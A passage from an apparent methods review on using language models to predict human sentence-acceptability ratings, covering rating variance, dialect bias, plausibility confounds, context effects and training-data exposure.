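A model that answers 4 matches a human average of 4 whether the speakers are unsure or divided by dialect. Asking the same people again later would help tell these cases apart, since speakers divided by dialect should repeat their answers and unsure speakers often won't. Hu and colleagues found a split like this over "himself" and "themselves" in Dentella and colleagues' data.

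Repeated runs of a model don't reproduce this variation. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, collected ratings of how plausible sentences are from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' averages correlated well with people's, but their ratings varied far less, even at a temperature of 1.5. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that a model has learned from so many writers that each of its ratings is like an average over $N$ people. Averaging divides the variance by $N$, so

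$$N = \frac{\text{variance of people's ratings}}{\text{variance of the model's ratings}}$$

If people's ratings of a sentence have a standard deviation of 1.6 and the model's have one of 0.4, the model's ratings vary as much as averages of $N = 2.56/0.16 = 16$ people's ratings would. But $N$ depends on the temperature, which the researcher chooses. At temperature zero, the same model's ratings hardly vary, so $N$ becomes very large. Sentences that divide speakers would better test whether a model's rating is like an average. If it is, a sentence that half of speakers rate 1 and half rate 7 should get about a 4. A model that has learned mainly one variety of the language should instead give it a 1 or a 7.

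A higher temperature would widen the spread of a model's ratings, but not necessarily on the sentences that people disagree about. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, models' ratings of tweets varied less than people's, and the tweets people disagreed about were mostly not those on which the models' ratings varied. A model's uncertainty about its next token therefore isn't a substitute for disagreement among speakers. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of metaphor ratings, concludes that research on individual differences still requires human participants.

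### Dialects

The average also depends on who the raters are. Suppose 20 of 100 raters speak a dialect in which "He be working" is grammatical and give it a 7, while the other 80 give it a 2. The average is 3, so a model that answers 3 agrees perfectly with the average even though neither group gave that rating.

African American English has over 30 million speakers and consistent rules of its own, including negative concord, where two negatives express a single negation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on tweets in this dialect paired with standard American versions. All six tended to prefer standard continuations even when the text began in the dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Syntactic features, especially negative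 concord, triggered the preference most strongly.

This experiment measured continuations, so it doesn't show what ratings the models would give. A Gemini model wrote the standard versions, so the tested models' preference for them may partly be a preference for machine-written text. A low rating for "ain't nobody" wouldn't prove that a model has learned nothing about the dialect, because the researchers shifted the models towards it without any training, by adjusting their internal activity along a direction that separates the two varieties.

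Asking a model to answer as a speaker of the dialect may not solve the problem. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' attempts at non-standard varieties often contained grammatical errors and reinforced stereotypes. The AI systems that Catasso tested in German also judged regional variants by the standard language. A better design would record which variety each human rater speaks and compare the model's ratings with each group's.

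### Influences other than grammar

A model could match people's average ratings perfectly and still disagree with linguists' grammaticality labels. Juzek (2025), in *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)*, collected over 34,000 ratings of 1,000 sentences from syntax textbooks and *Linguistic Inquiry*. If an average above the midpoint of the seven-point scale counts as acceptable, people's ratings match the linguists' labels for 83.3% of the sentences, with 89.3% agreement on those labelled grammatical and 69.6% on those labelled ungrammatical. For example, "John perfectly rolled the ball" is marked ungrammatical with an asterisk in the original source but averaged 6.22, so a model that rated it 6 would agree with speakers but not with the linguist.

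The dataset also contains many intermediate cases, with 42.6% of sentences averaging between 2.5 and 5.5. When Juzek trained BERT to predict whether people would accept a sentence, it was 83% accurate on all sentences and 94% accurate on a set without the intermediate ones. Part of that gain comes from the mix of sentences, because answering "acceptable" every time would have scored 71% and 86%. But BERT also correctly rejected 9 of the 12 clearly bad sentences, compared with 23 of 44 bad sentences in the full test. A test of clear cases is easier and leaves out many of the sentences linguists argue about.

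Plausibility is one reason why ratings and labels differ. Vázquez Martínez cites evidence that it strongly affects people's judgments even in a forced choice, and points out that automatically built benchmarks contain odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". If a model also gives low ratings to implausible sentences, the two sets of ratings will correlate whether or not the model has learned the grammar. A partial correlation removes this shared influence:

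$$r_{hm \cdot x} = \frac{r_{hm} - r_{hx}r_{mx}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{hx}^2)(1 - r_{mx}^2)}}$$

Suppose people's acceptability ratings correlate at .72 with the model's, and plausibility correlates at .6 with people's ratings and .7 with the model's. The partial correlation controlling for plausibility is .53, so the agreement is much weaker among equally plausible sentences. The plausibility ratings should come from separate human participants, because a model's own plausibility ratings might contain the same biases as its acceptability ratings.

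The same formula can also control for sentence length and word frequency. SLOR corrects string probabilities for both, but ratings need either a statistical control like this one or closely matched sentence pairs.

### Silent repair

Readers often understand a faulty sentence as the one the writer probably meant, and a model may rate that repaired version instead of the one in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues suggested this for "The mother gave the candle the daughter". It could also explain the error about Jack and Sally. Adding "for" gives the grammatical sentence "Jack asked for Sally to be allowed to take care of herself", so a model that makes this repair could prefer "herself" without simply matching the pronoun to the nearer name.

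A researcher could test this by giving the model the version with "herself" in a new session and asking who needs permission. The answer "Sally" would suggest that the model had repaired the sentence. But a repaired interpretation doesn't always raise the rating. People know what "Every child have studied" means and can still object to it. Better evidence would come from two sets of ungrammatical sentences that people rate equally low, one in which adding a single word would fix each sentence and one in which each sentence needs several changes. If the model rates only the easily fixed sentences higher than people do, repair is the likely reason.

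### Context before the sentence

Lau, Armendariz and colleagues found in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) that people's ratings move towards the middle of the scale when a sentence follows other text. Lappin attributes this compression to two causes: reading the text uses up attention, and a relevant text makes a faulty sentence easier to understand. The second cause would explain why a relevant text raised the low ratings more than an irrelevant one did. A correlation can't detect compression because it doesn't depend on how widely the ratings are spread.

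Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, tested whether pictures have the same effect as text. They took 75 sentences from news, books and Wikipedia and made three damaged versions of each by using an old translation system to translate it into Czech, French or German and back. People and seven models rated each sentence from 1 to 4, either alone or after a relevant or irrelevant picture.

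The pictures made almost no difference to people's ratings. Original sentences averaged 3.54 both alone and after a relevant picture, and damaged ones averaged 1.96 alone and 2.02 after a relevant picture. But two of the four models whose ratings best matched people's showed clear compression after a picture. Lappin explains that people can ignore a picture when they judge a sentence, whereas a model processes the sentence together with everything earlier in the prompt. A high correlation with people's ratings doesn't show that a model uses the scale as people do. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at .87 to .89 in all three conditions, but of the models tested, only Qwen2.5-7B spread its ratings over the scale in anything like the way people did.

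The mix of original and damaged sentences also makes these correlations easier to achieve. We can calculate from the human averages and standard deviations that a rater who gave all original sentences one score and all damaged sentences a lower one would reach a correlation of at least .57.

Text before the sentence can have much larger effects on a model. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) compared string probabilities within minimal pairs after different kinds of text. Unrelated sentences from Wikipedia did not reduce accuracy. After long stretches of ungrammatical sentences, however, the models gave the worse sentence the higher probability more than half the time, apparently because they had adapted to the errors. These were older models and the study didn't use ratings, but the result is a reason to check how practice sentences affect ratings,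 since some of them are usually bad on purpose. Kardinata, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) did study ratings in *Assessing the Effect of Context in Multi-domain Acceptability Judgment*, and found that cues about where a sentence would appear shifted them by amounts that depended on the model and the domain.

### Exposure to the test sentences

A model may also agree with published judgments because its training text contained them, which is a particular risk with the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences. Liu and Reiter used these sentences again to test models released long after the human study, but they raise the opposite concern, that models may have seen too few such unusual sentences.

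If a model can complete a test sentence word for word from its opening, its training text probably contained that sentence. Failure to complete it is weak evidence that the training text did not contain it, because training on a sentence can influence its rating even when the model can't reproduce it.

Contrasts on which linguists and ordinary speakers disagree, such as the one with "There is likely a man to appear", are more informative. A model that regularly matches the journal's judgments in such cases has probably learned from linguists' writing. Copying labels would also make a model score above people overall, as most of Liu and Reiter's models did, but so could the low temperature and the absence of human lapses in attention.

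The structure of the dataset allows another check. Most contrasts have one pair of sentences taken from an article and seven that Sprouse and colleagues wrote later. If a model has learned the article's judgments, it should do better on the article's own pair. That pair might simply be easier, so people's results serve as the control:

$$\text{exposure effect} = (M_{\text{article}} - M_{\text{new}}) - (H_{\text{article}} - H_{\text{new}})$$

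where $M$ is the model's accuracy and $H$ is people's. If a model scores 96% on the articles' pairs and 90% on the others, while people score 93% and 92%, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. The check would miss exposure to the full dataset, which has put all eight pairs online.

Jang and colleagues avoided most of this risk by taking their news and book sentences from 2025 and using models released by early that year, so the human ratings didn't exist when the models were trained. GPT-4o reached .89 and Qwen2.5-7B .84 on sentences without pictures, about as high as GPT-3.5's .81 to .84 on translated sentences whose ratings had been public for years. Models can evidently agree with people about damage from machine translation without having memorised the ratings. Memorisation may still contribute to agreement on the subtler contrasts in syntax articles.

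A model could rate new sentences, like those of Cuneo and colleagues, by applying published generalisations about the construction. Invented words would make those generalisations harder to apply. A prompt could define "to brindle" as "to say in a slow, bored voice" and ask for ratings of "What did Gabriel brindle that she ate?" and the matching statement. Another version could define "to brindle" as just "to say". No article contains a judgment of either question. People could rate the same sentences after reading the same definitions.
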